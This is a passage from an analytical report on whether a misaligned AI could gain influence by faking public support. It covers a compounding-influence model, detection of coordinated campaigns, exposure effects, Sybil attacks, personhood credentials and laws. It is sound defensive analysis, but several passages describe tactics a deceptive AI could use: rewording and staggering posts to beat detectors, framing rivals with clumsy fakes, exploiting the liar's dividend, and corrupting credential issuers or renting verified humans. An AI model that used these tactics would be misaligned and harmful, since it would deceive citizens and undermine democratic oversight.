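Some gains are much harder than others to convert into further influence. Stolen money is easy to move, but a bus contract has terms, inspectors and an end date, and it doesn't give its holder a seat on the council. Each conversion also brings more contact with people who have reasons to look closely, such as auditors and losing bidders. Whether an AI can gain a lasting share of influence depends on what fraction of each gain it can use to obtain the next one.

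### How much the AI could gain

A small model shows why this fraction matters so much. The numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Let *r* be the misaligned AI's share of the world's resources, and let *w* be the weight of non-fungible arenas, meaning the fraction of all influence that depends on things like trust and apparent support. In the rest of the world, the AI gets influence in proportion to its resources. In the non-fungible arenas, faking multiplies the effect of its resources by *k*, while the honest majority's resources, 1 − *r*, have their ordinary effect. The AI's share of all influence is then

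(1 − *w*) × *r* + *w* × *kr* / (*kr* + 1 − *r*).

If *k* is 1, faking adds nothing and the formula reduces to *r*, as the symmetry argument predicts. Suppose the AI has 1% of resources and non-fungible arenas have a weight of 10%. With *k* = 10, the AI gets 0.9% from the rest of the world. In the non-fungible arenas it has an effective weight of 0.10 against the majority's 0.99, so it gets about 9.2% of them, which adds another 0.9% and brings its total share to about 1.8%. With *k* = 100, the total is 5.9%. Even if faking were unlimited and the AI took every non-fungible arena, it would have 10.9%.

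So if the gain happens only once, the non-fungible arenas limit its size. An honest majority that started with 99% would keep at least 89%. Dai's point applies, since a tenth of the future is a lot to lose, but the majority would still be in charge.

The result changes if the AI can convert its gain into resources and start another round. The table shows the AI's resources after each round, with *k* = 10, for different fractions of the gain converted.

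| Round | Converts all of the gain | Converts a quarter | Converts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 2.4% | 1.0% |

With full conversion, an AI with *k* = 10 overtakes the one-time gain of an AI with *k* = 100 in the fourth round. In the fifth it passes 10.9%, the most that unlimited faking could achieve without conversion, and in the thirteenth it would have more than half of everything. While the AI is small, each round multiplies its share by a little under 1.9, and this compounding soon matters more than the size of any single gain. The investment fund manager raised the same worry at the start of the debate. His remedy was to invest as his competitor did, but an honest majority can't copy a deceptive AI.

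A quarter of the gain is enough for growth, but only slow growth. The AI takes five rounds to go from 1% to 2.4%, and a round might last as long as an election cycle. So someone who thinks counterfeits are powerful but hard to convert should expect a much smaller problem than someone who thinks they are weak but easy to convert.

The model can also account for the objections to the earlier premises. If a good reputation makes the honest side's resources twice as effective in the non-fungible arenas, *k*, the AI's multiplier relative to the majority's, falls from 10 to 5, and the AI's first-round share falls from 1.8% to 1.4%. If honesty were as effective as faking, the AI would have no advantage.

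If human deceivers instead hold 5% of resources and fake as well as the AI does, the AI's first-round share falls to about 1.5%, so competition from other deceivers does reduce its gain. But the honest people, who had 94% of resources, now have only 90.7% of influence, and most of what they lose goes to human deceivers.

The model keeps *k* the same however many fakes there are, and it assumes that the honest majority never changes its behaviour. Either assumption could make the later rounds far too favourable to the AI. If people stopped believing fakes after the third round, *k* would fall to 1 and the AI's share would stop growing. But the AI would keep the 5.4% it had already converted into contracts, money and offices, rather than falling back to 1%. It would hold these unless someone took them away, even if nobody still believed in the crowd.

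The remaining premise is that the majority does not stop the deceiver. Christiano makes an exception for a majority that can "agree to crush anyone unscrupulous", but such a majority has quite a lot to do. People have to notice that the support is false, work out who is behind it, and agree on what to do before the AI has converted much of what it gained, or else be able to undo the conversion afterwards. If they manage this, an AI with 1% of the world's resources ought to lose, however well it lies.

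## Why counterfeits are exposed and lose value

Fake crowds leave traces, and people who discover them change how they treat the cause and everyone connected with it. Fakes also become less useful as they become more common. These effects limit what a misaligned AI could gain by faking support year after year. They don't require new laws or identity checks, though some of them also hurt honest people.

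### Traces of coordination

Three hundred residents who each decide to write to the council will write on different days and in different words. An operator with three hundred accounts has to make them push for the same thing before the same vote, so they may post the same text, become active within minutes of one another, share the same links, or reply to the same few people.

Buying views leaves traces too. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* reports on a Bloomberg analysis of 130 fake videos and newspaper pages that a pro-Russian network posted on X before the 2026 midterms. Researchers noticed that a post's views could climb to 200,000 within an hour and then abruptly stop growing. One video had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. When that many real people watch a video, some usually like or repost it, and the view count keeps rising slowly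 afterwards.

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns on several continents and found similar patterns in all of them. It explains this partly by the fact that hired workers don't share their employers' aims. People paid to pose as citizens have little reason to spend time making each persona distinctive, so their accounts behave alike. The study adds that any information campaign has to coordinate its messages, which makes the pattern hard to hide.

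AI weakens the part of this explanation that concerns hired workers. An AI agent doesn't cut corners out of boredom, and it can easily give each of four hundred accounts its own style. But the operator still wants all four hundred to argue for the same thing. AI will therefore probably evade detection methods that look for identical wording, but have much more trouble with methods that compare what posts mean.

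*TeleTwin* (2026) tested this by planting AI-written campaigns among up to 195 real channels on the messaging app Telegram. Each campaign had ten channels, each posting four times a day on the campaign's theme. The scores below give the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is guessing.

| Planted campaign | Looks for identical text | Looks for matching times | Compares meaning |
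|---|---|---|---|
| Copied posts, sent together | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Copied posts, sent at staggered times | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Reworded posts, sent together | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Reworded posts, staggered | 0.41 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| A different persona for each channel, staggered | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Rewording the posts made the text check useless, and staggering them made the timing check useless. Comparing the posts' meaning worked every time, even when the campaign's channels posted in different languages. This is encouraging, but ten channels that each push one theme four times a day are easy to spot among fewer than two hundred. A campaign that posted once a week, or that backed a cause thousands of real people already supported, would be much harder to find.

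Genuine supporters act alike too, and the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, cautions that a group of matching accounts doesn't prove an intent to manipulate.

### From single posts to whole accounts

People are poor at telling whether AI wrote an individual post. *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (SMC España, 2026) reports that 1,122 people compared real social media posts about the 2024 US presidential debate with AI-written ones. They identified the AI's post in 58.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to credit negative posts to humans and positive ones to AI. A councillor who judges letters by tone would probably mistake an angry fake for a real one.

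Detection software has trouble with single posts too, especially when they differ from its training data. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that its detectors did far better when they judged a user by many messages.

A detector that is unreliable on a single post can still identify fake accounts if it checks many posts from each. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 70% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 30% of human ones. If we check 20 posts per account and call an account fake when at least 11 are flagged, we catch about 95% of the AI accounts and mislabel fewer than 2% of the human ones, assuming the errors are independent.

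The result is less useful in practice for two reasons. The errors may not be independent, since someone who writes stiffly in a second language may set off the detector every time. A 2% error rate is also high if only one account in a hundred is fake. Among 10,000 accounts, the rule would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag about 170 real people, who would make up nearly two-thirds of the flagged accounts.

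Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), by one of the researchers who uncovered the fox8 botnet in 2023, describes more than a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams using text from ChatGPT. Neither bot-detection software nor AI models trained to recognise AI text could tell them from people. The researchers found them because the operators had carelessly failed to remove posts in which ChatGPT refused a request and described itself as an AI. The detectors in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* have since identified bots in data from fox8 almost perfectly, but they may do worse against operators who delete the refusals.

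*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, *PLOS ONE*, November 2026) is the clearest attempt to detect whole campaigns. Grimme placed messages written by GPT among real social media posts and compared several detectors. The best was based on the language model RoBERTa. He then combined its results by user, period and topic, which revealed the small campaigns he had planted.

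When he applied the method to real posts from the 2024 US presidential election, he found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. This finding is weaker than the one from planted campaigns, where a researcher knows which posts are fake and can count the method's mistakes, because nobody has a list of the fake posts from the election. Some of the growth may also come from real people who let AI polish their own posts, which isn't the kind of fakery that matters here.

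Pooling works only when there is enough content to pool. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study of the same problem, found that unreliable classifiers can still reveal a campaign as long as it spreads a lot of artificial content at once. Pooling would not have detected the two or three impatient strangers who pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils.

Some researchers no longer try to determine whether a machine wrote a post. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Is Making Disinformation Harder to Spot*, a team that studied comments under BBC News videos on YouTube describes looking for replies that steer a discussion towards a more divisive subject. An operator can't easily disguise this, because steering the discussion is the purpose of the reply. Real people also steer discussions off course, so the method finds disruptive comments but does not identify who wrote them.

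Detection also depends on who is looking. The Straits Times' *Aim is to ‘polarise’* reports that researchers at McGill University identified nearly 300 Instagram and TikTok accounts that used AI to fabricate statements by real influencers, and that TikTok's warning for synthetic content had appeared on only 4% of the accounts. Both platforms removed the accounts after the study. Salon reports that outside researchers have lost access to the platform data they need to monitor such campaigns.

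Detection may come after a campaign has gained most of its benefit. Di Marco and colleagues estimated how far posts could spread from accounts that Twitter had removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns. Several campaigns' accounts were positioned to spread posts at least as far as users chosen from the core of the network. The coordinated accounts in Britain's 2019 election had little influence by comparison. These estimates cover only detected campaigns, and nobody knows how many others there were or whether they did better.

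### The moment of use

Fake people can write, click and telephone, but they can't vote, give evidence under oath or fill the seats at a public meeting. The invented residents can win the bus contract only if real councillors vote for it, and any of those councillors might try to contact a few residents first.

They don't need to check every letter. Suppose 300 of the 4,000 letters are genuine, and a clerk picks five at random and follows up each one until he knows whether the sender exists. The chance that all five are real is about two in a million. At the £2 a letter assumed earlier, checking five costs £10, compared with £8,000 for all 4,000. If senders rarely answer, he will have to chase more than five, and he should treat a long run of dead addresses as a warning.

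A deceiver could hire real people to come to the meeting, but it would pay roughly what anyone else would to fill the hall, and it would have to trust every one of them to keep quiet. Much of a counterfeit's advantage is that it is cheap, and hiring people removes that advantage.

A check at the moment of use protects a decision well against false participants but poorly against misled ones. It shows that the people acting are real, but little about the evidence they acted on. Officials at a polling station may confirm who a voter is, but they don't ask where she got her opinions. If a false crowd has already convinced real residents, they will come to the meeting in person, give their true addresses and speak sincerely.

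Some decisions have no such moment. When fox8's bots replied to and reposted one another, X's recommendation system counted this as interest and showed their posts to more people, without any official having to sign anything. The same is true when an AI search tool repeats an accusation from a new website, or when a poll with a few dozen false respondents becomes a headline.

Decisions not to act are probably the largest group. A councillor drops an amendment because she thinks the town is against it, or a bus driver who has seen the system fail decides not to write in. A teacher who might have stood for the council decides against it after a month of abuse from accounts that turn out to have no real people behind them. None of them announces the decision, so nothing prompts anyone to ask whether the crowd they feared was real.

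Other decisions offer a chance to check whether support is real, but nobody has the time or the wish to do it. Collin could have asked who Jigar Kumar was, but he was a tired volunteer working alone. A consultant who has sold a client twenty thousand supportive emails has no reason to find out how many are real.

### After people find out

Michael Pfau and colleagues tested the effects of exposing front groups in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007). They showed people messages from groups whose names hid the companies paying for them. The campaigns moved opinion in the companies' favour while people didn't know who was paying, but backfired on the companies when the researchers revealed it.

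When fake endorsements are exposed, people can reasonably end up believing a claim less than they did before seeing them. The resident who gave the bus claim a 30% chance of being true reached 96% after ten endorsements. When she learns that one operator wrote all ten, she should return to 30%, but she has also learned that the claim's backer resorted to fraud. If backers with a bad case are three times as likely to do that as backers with a good one, her odds fall from 0.43 to a third of that, which is a belief of about 13%.

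Opinions about the subject itself often recover more slowly than opinions about the sponsor. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 experiments in which people learned that something they had been told was false. On average, corrections didn't entirely remove the effect of the false information. They worked less well if people had heard it several times or from a source that seemed credible. Corrections may therefore work less well against false crowds, which repeat a claim, and impersonators, who make its source seem credible.

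When an AI immediately retracted its own case for a conspiracy theory, belief in the theory fell below its starting point. A resident who reads in a newspaper eight months later that some letters about buses were fake gets a much weaker correction, if she sees the article at all.

Warning people beforehand doesn't solve this either. Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle (2021) showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments that posed as ordinary readers' views, after giving some of them one of three kinds of warning. Even after a warning, the comments could shift people's opinions and made them less certain. Only warnings that rebutted the specific arguments people were about to read protected them, and only temporarily.

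Exposure does more harm to a deceiver who can be identified. Pfau's sponsors were identifiable companies with reputations to lose. A sockpuppet's reputation isn't tied to its operator, who loses only an account when a platform removes it. X suspended 80% of the accounts that Bloomberg had linked to the pro-Russian videos, and researchers saw new ones appear. Whoever was behind Jia Tan lost the name and two years' work but could in principle start again.

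The penalty can also fall on the wrong person. The network studied at McGill stole influencers' faces, and one of them, a Canadian named Jasmin Laine, had to deny that anyone had paid her to say things she had never said. Similarly, if somebody found invented letters supporting the bus proposal, residents might blame the honest AI that campaigned for it openly. A deceiver could exploit this by faking clumsy support for a rival and waiting for somebody to notice.

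Exposing a fraud reduces trust even in honest groups with no connection to it. Edward Walker and Andrew Le, in *Poisoning the Well* (2023), found in survey experiments that revealing one advocacy group as a front for a hidden sponsor reduced trust in advocacy groups generally.

### What an endorsement is worth among fakes

Once people know that some accounts are fake, they trust all of them less. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports a company's estimate that, in periods including debate week, as many as one in four replies on X about Georgia's race for governor came from inauthentic accounts. The estimate relies on the company's own judgment of which accounts were inauthentic, so it may be too high or too low. But voters who believe it would discount replies from real people too.

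Take the strangers who endorse a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4. Now let a share *f* of the accounts be fakes that endorse the claim whether or not it is true. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of

(0.6 × (1 − *f*) + *f*) / (0.4 × (1 − *f*) + *f*).

The table shows how this affects the resident who starts at 30%, assuming she knows the share of fakes and comes across accounts at random.

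| Share of accounts that are fake | Likelihood ratio of one endorsement | Belief after ten endorsements | Endorsements needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 96% | 8 |
| A quarter | 1.27 | 83% | 13 |
| Half | 1.14 | 62% | 23 |
| Nine in ten | 1.02 | 35% | 145 |

Public awareness of fake accounts limits what a deceiver can gain. If nine accounts in ten are fake and people know it, ten endorsements persuade hardly anyone. The deceiver can add more accounts, but that raises the share of fakes and makes each endorsement count for even less.

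Refusals keep their value in this example. Fake accounts never decline to endorse, so a refusal must come from a genuine person, and it still multiplies the odds by two-thirds. When half the accounts are fake, one refusal cancels about three endorsements. An honest critic of the bus system might therefore still be heard when its honest supporters can't, at least until someone starts faking critics too.

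The economist George Akerlof described a similar process in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose that half the used cars in a town are good and half are bad ones, known as lemons. A good car is worth £2,000 to a buyer and £1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth £1,000 to a buyer and £800 to its owner. Only the owner knows which kind he has, so a buyer will pay at most the average, £1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell for that. Buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls to £1,000. No good cars are sold, even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

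The same can happen with letters to a council. A resident who spends an evening writing is a bit like the owner of a good car, because the council can't tell her letter from a fake. When councillors start to discount letters, some residents decide that writing isn't worth an evening. Fakes then make up a larger share of the letters, so councillors discount letters further and more residents stop writing. In the worst case, no real residents write and the council learns nothing from its mail.

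The comparison isn't exact, because lemons still sell at the price of lemons, while a letter that everyone assumes is fake is worth nothing even to the faker. Many people also write because they feel strongly, whatever they expect the council to do with the letter. Millions of people still sent genuine comments on net neutrality, although few of them can have known how many comments were fake.

### Why nobody being believed is no rescue

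As the table shows, dilution doesn't cancel the deceiver's advantage or undo the effects of the faking. The resident can't tell a real endorsement from a fake one, so she has to discount both equally. If half the accounts are fake, a proposal with real supporters needs 23 of them to have the effect that 8 had before. The deceiver can create another 15 accounts in an afternoon, while the honest campaigner has to find 15 more people who agree.

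Discounting also gives liars a defence. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly claim it is fake. They called this the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals, then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. The false claim raised support for the politician, both among his own party's voters and among others. It worked better than saying nothing or apologising.

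They also found that the claim worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and that it didn't reduce people's trust in the media in general. Video may offer less protection now, because these experiments came before the AI video tools that campaigns used in 2026. The finding is already discouraging for letters, petitions and posts, which are all text.

Bad detectors make such denials easier. Dawn's *Dubious AI detectors drive ‘pay-to-humanise’ scam*, an AFP report, describes how pro-government influencers in Hungary claimed that AI had written an entire document setting out the opposition's election campaign, and circulated results from a tool called JustDone AI as proof. AFP's fact-checkers tested that tool and two others on human writing and on nonsense. All three reported high levels of AI content in both, then offered to make the text seem human for a fee.

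How much a deceiver gains when nobody is believed, compared with when it is believed itself, depends on what it already has. Suppose the council acts on a claim once it thinks the claim is more likely than not. Before it has the contract, the deceiver needs to raise the councillors' confidence that the AI system will save money from 30% to above 50%. If they believe endorsements, ten fake ones raise it to 96% and the deceiver wins the contract, but if they believe nobody, it stays at 30% and the deceiver wins nothing.

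Two years later the same system is running the buses badly, and ten drivers independently say so. The councillors again start at 30%, this time for the probability that the system is failing. If they believe the drivers, they reach 96% and end the contract. If they have learned to ignore such reports, they stay at 30% and the deceptive system keeps the contract, so general disbelief now helps it as much as successful fakery did before.

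A deceiver would therefore do best if people believed it at first and later stopped believing anyone. Its own fakes, once exposed, could help cause that distrust, but it could hardly control the timing, and the distrust might come before it had gained anything.

General disbelief also protects honest holders of influence. If a council ignores anonymous accusations, ten invented drivers can't talk it out of a good contract. Since an honest majority starts with nearly all the influence, it might seem to gain the most when nobody can be talked out of anything. In the earlier model, the AI's share of influence does stop growing once people stop believing fakes.

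But the majority can only stop a deceiver if its members believe one another about what the deceiver has done. They would need evidence such as the drivers' reports, a clerk's finding that five out of five letters were invented, or a researcher's list of suspicious accounts. A deceiver can call any of this evidence fake, and that will sound more reasonable the more fakes people have seen.

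## Stopping counterfeits instead of copying them

If a council could keep invented residents out of its inbox, nobody would have to prove afterwards which letters were fake. An honest AI wouldn't have to match the fakes either, because a majority doesn't need to copy a minority's tactics if it can block them. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, because computers on a network also have to count participants without seeing who they are.

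### Why a count needs someone to vouch for it

Networks often guard against a faulty machine by giving several machines the same job and comparing their answers. This fails if one machine can pose as several. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur named this attack and proved four short results about networks where no trusted authority verifies each machine's identity.

One defence is to require computing work for every identity. Suppose the council's website makes each letter writer solve a puzzle that keeps the weakest home computer busy for an hour. Douceur's first result is that someone with 4,000 times the computing power of that machine can still present 4,000 identities. The puzzle limits the number of fakes in proportion to the faker's computing power but doesn't prevent them.

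Even that cap holds only if the council tests everyone at once. If residents may solve their puzzles whenever they like, one home computer can solve 4,000 of them in under six months.

The other two results concern vouching. If the council accepts anyone whom ten accepted residents vouch for, a faker who gets ten false residents accepted can use them to admit as many more as he likes. The vouchers must also all test newcomers at the same time. If 3,000 honest residents each test when convenient, a single weak machine can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 300 accepted. Douceur concluded that only a central authority can prevent such attacks in a large system, unless everyone has nearly equal resources and tests newcomers at the same time.

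A price per identity would still help an honest majority. In the earlier model, faking multiplied the effect of the AI's resources by *k*. If every voice costs everyone the same, an AI with 1% of the resources can afford about 1% of the voices that everyone together could buy, and *k* falls towards 1. But it reaches 1 only if honest people spend on letters as freely as the AI does, which they won't. A council that counted letters this way would also give its rich residents more weight than its poor ones.

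### How a personhood credential works

Proof of personhood relies on an authority instead of a price. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. It works roughly like this:

1. A resident enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, using evidence that at some point required her to turn up in person. A passport would do. The issuer checks that it hasn't given her a credential before, then puts one on her phone.
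2. When a website asks for proof, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
3. The phone also gives the site a pseudonym, which is always the same for her on that site and different on every other. The site can recognise her when she returns, but sites can't compare notes about her, even with the issuer's help.
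4. The site decides how many accounts each pseudonym may have, and can ban one that breaks its rules.
5. The credential expires, or she has to prove again that it is hers, which limits the use of stolen ones.

The design depends on two things that AI systems can't do, which are to pass for a person offline and to break modern cryptography.

Each issuer gives a person one credential, but Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. If the council accepts five issuers and allows one account for each credential, a determined resident can open five accounts. They think the added choice and privacy justify this. Even a limit of five would certainly have changed the net neutrality docket, where one student apparently filed 7.7 million comments.

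A credential of this kind doesn't show where its holder lives, so the council would also need proof of residence. Adler and colleagues allow for combining the two.

### What existed by late 2026

The best-known system belongs to World, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the company's count, about 17.9 million people, or around 0.2% of the world's population, had signed up, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The dating app Tinder and the video-call service Zoom have adopted parts of the system, and Reddit's chief operating officer has suggested that some form of human verification may become inevitable, according to Fortune (2026).

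World's growth has been uneven. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists seven jurisdictions, including Spain, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea, that have banned World or taken regulatory action against it. In June 2026 the firm behind World had just laid off staff and planned to shrink in most of its markets, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. World sells three levels of assurance, and the lowest is a selfie check, which Adler and colleagues consider weak against modern AI.

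Governments may reach more people. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet holds an official record, and each person has only one in that state. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) works out how ordinary websites could use it. The wallet shows the record to a single registered issuer, which signs a batch of tokens without seeing them, much as someone could sign a document inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The resident's browser then uses one token per visit. The site learns that some person vouched for the visitor, and the issuer can't recognise the token later.

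Nobody has deployed this scheme, and the wallets aren't quite ready for it. The issuer counts the tokens it gives each pseudonym, but the current design lets a user delete a pseudonym and get a new one, so one person could keep collecting tokens. The anonymous tokens that Apple and the network company Cloudflare already use are tied to a device or a solved puzzle, not to a person. So at the end of 2026, a town council had no off-the-shelf way to limit letters to one per person.

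### Who is left out, who is watching, who is for hire

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees especially may struggle to get a credential. Porcelli's design also leaves out anyone without a suitable phone. If an elderly resident has always written to the council on paper, her letter might now count for less than a message from a verified account. The council could let her confirm the letter at the front desk, which is slower but excludes fewer people.

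Surveillance is harder to assess because the cryptography gives only partial protection. A site and an issuer can't use the credential itself to link a visit to a name. But a government that issues credentials can know who holds one, and if someone collects tokens moments before visiting a site, the timing makes it easier to link them to the visit. People who don't trust the cryptography may stop speaking even if it works. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics and then dismiss unverified speech as the work of bots.

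Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019, shows how paying verified people can concentrate control of their accounts. Its users proved they were human by solving picture puzzles during the same two minutes, every one to three weeks, so one person could not easily hold two accounts. The puzzles kept bots out, but *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that by May 2022 just 23 entities, fewer than 0.6% of the total, controlled at least 40% of the accounts. In the best cases, operators the paper calls "puppeteers" paid people to pass the test and hand over their keys. The rewards at stake were only $2 to $14 each time. Nikulin founded Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

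Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents post jobs for human workers. The jobs include credential fraud and getting around login checks, and the median payment is $25. At that rate, 4,000 verified letters would cost $100,000, about 50 times as much per letter as the broadband industry paid per fake comment. Fifty verified poll respondents, enough to reverse the lead in some of the polls Westwood studied, would cost $1,250. Credentials therefore make a large crowd expensive but hardly affect a small one, such as the few accounts that complained to the maintainer of XZ Utils.

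The $25 figure may be too low for a credential that people value. Someone who rents out her only credential risks a ban from every site where the renter misbehaves. But many people would never notice or care.

Issuers are the other weak point. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own use, and in Porcelli's scheme, every site that accepts a dishonest issuer admits its machines until somebody removes that issuer from the list. An AI that wanted to fake a crowd might find it cheaper to corrupt or break into one issuer than to rent thousands of people. Accepting several issuers spreads the power but means more issuers have to be protected.

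Even a perfect credential certifies only that an account belongs to a human. That person may be lying, following an employer's script or letting an AI run the account. Ohlhaver and colleagues consider keeping out humans who act like bots a much deeper problem than keeping out bots. If residents start to take a "verified human" badge to mean "independent neighbour", the badge gives deceivers another way to fake independence.

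### Signatures and call-backs

A personhood credential hides who its holder is, so it can't stop someone from posing as Marco Rubio. A digital signature can help because it identifies the speaker. A minister's office, for example, can keep a secret key and publish a matching public one. Software combines the secret key with the exact text or recording to produce a signature, which anyone can check against the public key. If a forger changes a single word, the check fails. An industry standard called Content Credentials attaches signed records to photographs and videos, showing each file's origin and edits.

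A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery when the speaker usually signs. If the minister signs 95% of her genuine statements, an impostor's statement is 20 times as likely to be unsigned as one of hers. If she signs half, it is only twice as likely. Most people sign nothing. The false accuser in the Talarico videos appeared as a private citizen, so no one expected a signature from him. Genuine secret recordings are also unsigned, so a politician caught on tape can cite the missing signature to claim the recording is fake.

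The best defence against impersonation in a live conversation is old and easy. The person who gets a request ends the call and calls back on a number he had before the request arrived. This would probably have exposed the fraud at Arup.

The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* describes a technical alternative that World launched for Zoom in October 2026. A blue badge shows that a participant is the same Orb-verified person connected to the account. The badge would help only in firms that require it on sensitive calls, and a firm disciplined enough to do that could probably also require a call-back by phone. Call-backs fail when the real person can't be reached or when the attacker controls the phone line. They are less useful against invented people, though the council could still call the retired traffic engineer's former employer.

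### What the law forbids

By December 2026 several laws covered some form of counterfeit person.

| Rule | What it covers | Who is liable | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people they are dealing with an AI; marking AI-generated content; labelling deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | The company that provides the system or the organisation that uses it, with fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Too new to have much of a record |
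| US fake-review rule (2024) | Fake reviews and testimonials, including those from people who don't exist; trade in fake followers and views for commercial ends | Businesses that create, sell or buy them | Warning letters to ten companies in December 2025 |
| US impersonation rule (2024) | Posing as a business or government body in commerce | The impostor | Five cases in the first year |
| California's bot law (2019) | Using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone in order to make a sale or influence a vote in an election | The person using the bot | Little that is visible |

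Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July, postponed other parts of the Act but changed little in Article 50. It did, however, give generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a way that software can detect.

The two US federal rules come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The impersonation rule doesn't cover posing as a private individual, though the FTC proposed in 2024 to extend it to do so. Laws in Maine and Utah also require businesses to disclose their use of AI in some dealings with consumers.

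None of these rules clearly covers the four thousand letters. They aren't product reviews, the invented residents aren't businesses or officials, and a council's vote on a bus contract isn't an election. The EU's labelling rule covers text published to inform the public, but it doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. General fraud laws may apply, as New York's did to the companies that faked the net neutrality comments, but that case took four years and the industry group that hired the companies went unpunished.

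The legal position of companies that make the tools is also unsettled. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing company, from offering a service that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. In December 2025, under a new administration, the FTC set aside its own order.

### An AI that nobody runs

All these laws place duties on people and organisations. A misaligned AI that ran a copied model on rented servers would have no operator to fine. The model's original developer might be traceable, but could fairly argue that it never supplied or controlled the copy.

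Proposals to tie every agent to a human face the same difficulty. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegation that runs from a person through several agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a deliberately speculative design, would require every agent to have a human owner who can pass it on to an heir. One of the unsolved problems it lists is that ownerless agents can decline to take part.

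Checking credentials can stop counterfeits even when there is nobody to punish. If the council accepted only letters with a valid credential, it would reject an ownerless AI's letters without having to find the AI or even know it existed. To get letters accepted, the AI would have to hire people, steal their credentials or subvert an issuer.

Adler and colleagues expect something similar where agents deal with strangers. They suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for their AI assistants without giving their names. Once most assistants with responsible owners carry such a voucher, people can treat a missing one as a warning sign and refuse to deal with the agent. This depends on wide adoption, because people can't infer anything from a missing voucher when hardly anyone uses them.

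### The defences proposed in Science

The January 2026 article by Schroeder and colleagues asks directly why well-meaning swarms of AI agents can't fight hostile ones on equal terms. It gives two reasons. Platforms tend to reward outrage and fear, which manipulators use freely. And well-meaning actors have ethical limits that rule out deception, impersonation and emotional exploitation. Its defences therefore aim to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be caught, without promising to prevent it:

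- detectors that watch live traffic for statistically unlikely coordination, under public audit;
- optional "AI shields" that let users label, demote or hide posts that probably come from a swarm;
- simulated swarms on artificial networks, for testing the detectors;
- clearly labelled defensive agents that answer a campaign after someone has verified it;
- better proof of where posts come from, including verified but anonymous accounts;
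- an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academics, charities and international bodies that would share evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.

They also want to cut the profits of firms that sell manipulation by denying advertising revenue to content from malicious swarms and discounting fake engagement when platforms rank posts.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could go wrong. A swarm could train itself to imitate a real grassroots movement, or abuse the shields by reporting honest opponents. The researchers call defensive agents perhaps the most dangerous measure on the list, because a government could use them to suppress dissent. Too many defensive agents would also crowd out human voices with machine text, even if every message were true.

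Platforms have weak reasons to cooperate, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, and some politicians benefit from manipulation themselves. The article therefore suggests serious penalties for platforms, such as removal from app stores or advertising markets, but acknowledges that a government could misuse those powers. Its proposals are reasoned but untested, and it does not estimate how much any of them would reduce a campaign's effect.

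The observatory addresses the honest majority's most important weakness, which is that its members can act against a deceiver only if they believe the same evidence about it. A report checked by several independent institutions is harder to dismiss as fake than one researcher's list of suspicious accounts. But the observatory would have to work much faster than investigators have so far, because a verified report that arrives eight months after the council has signed would mainly help the next council.

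### Honest AI as auditor, fact-checker and witness

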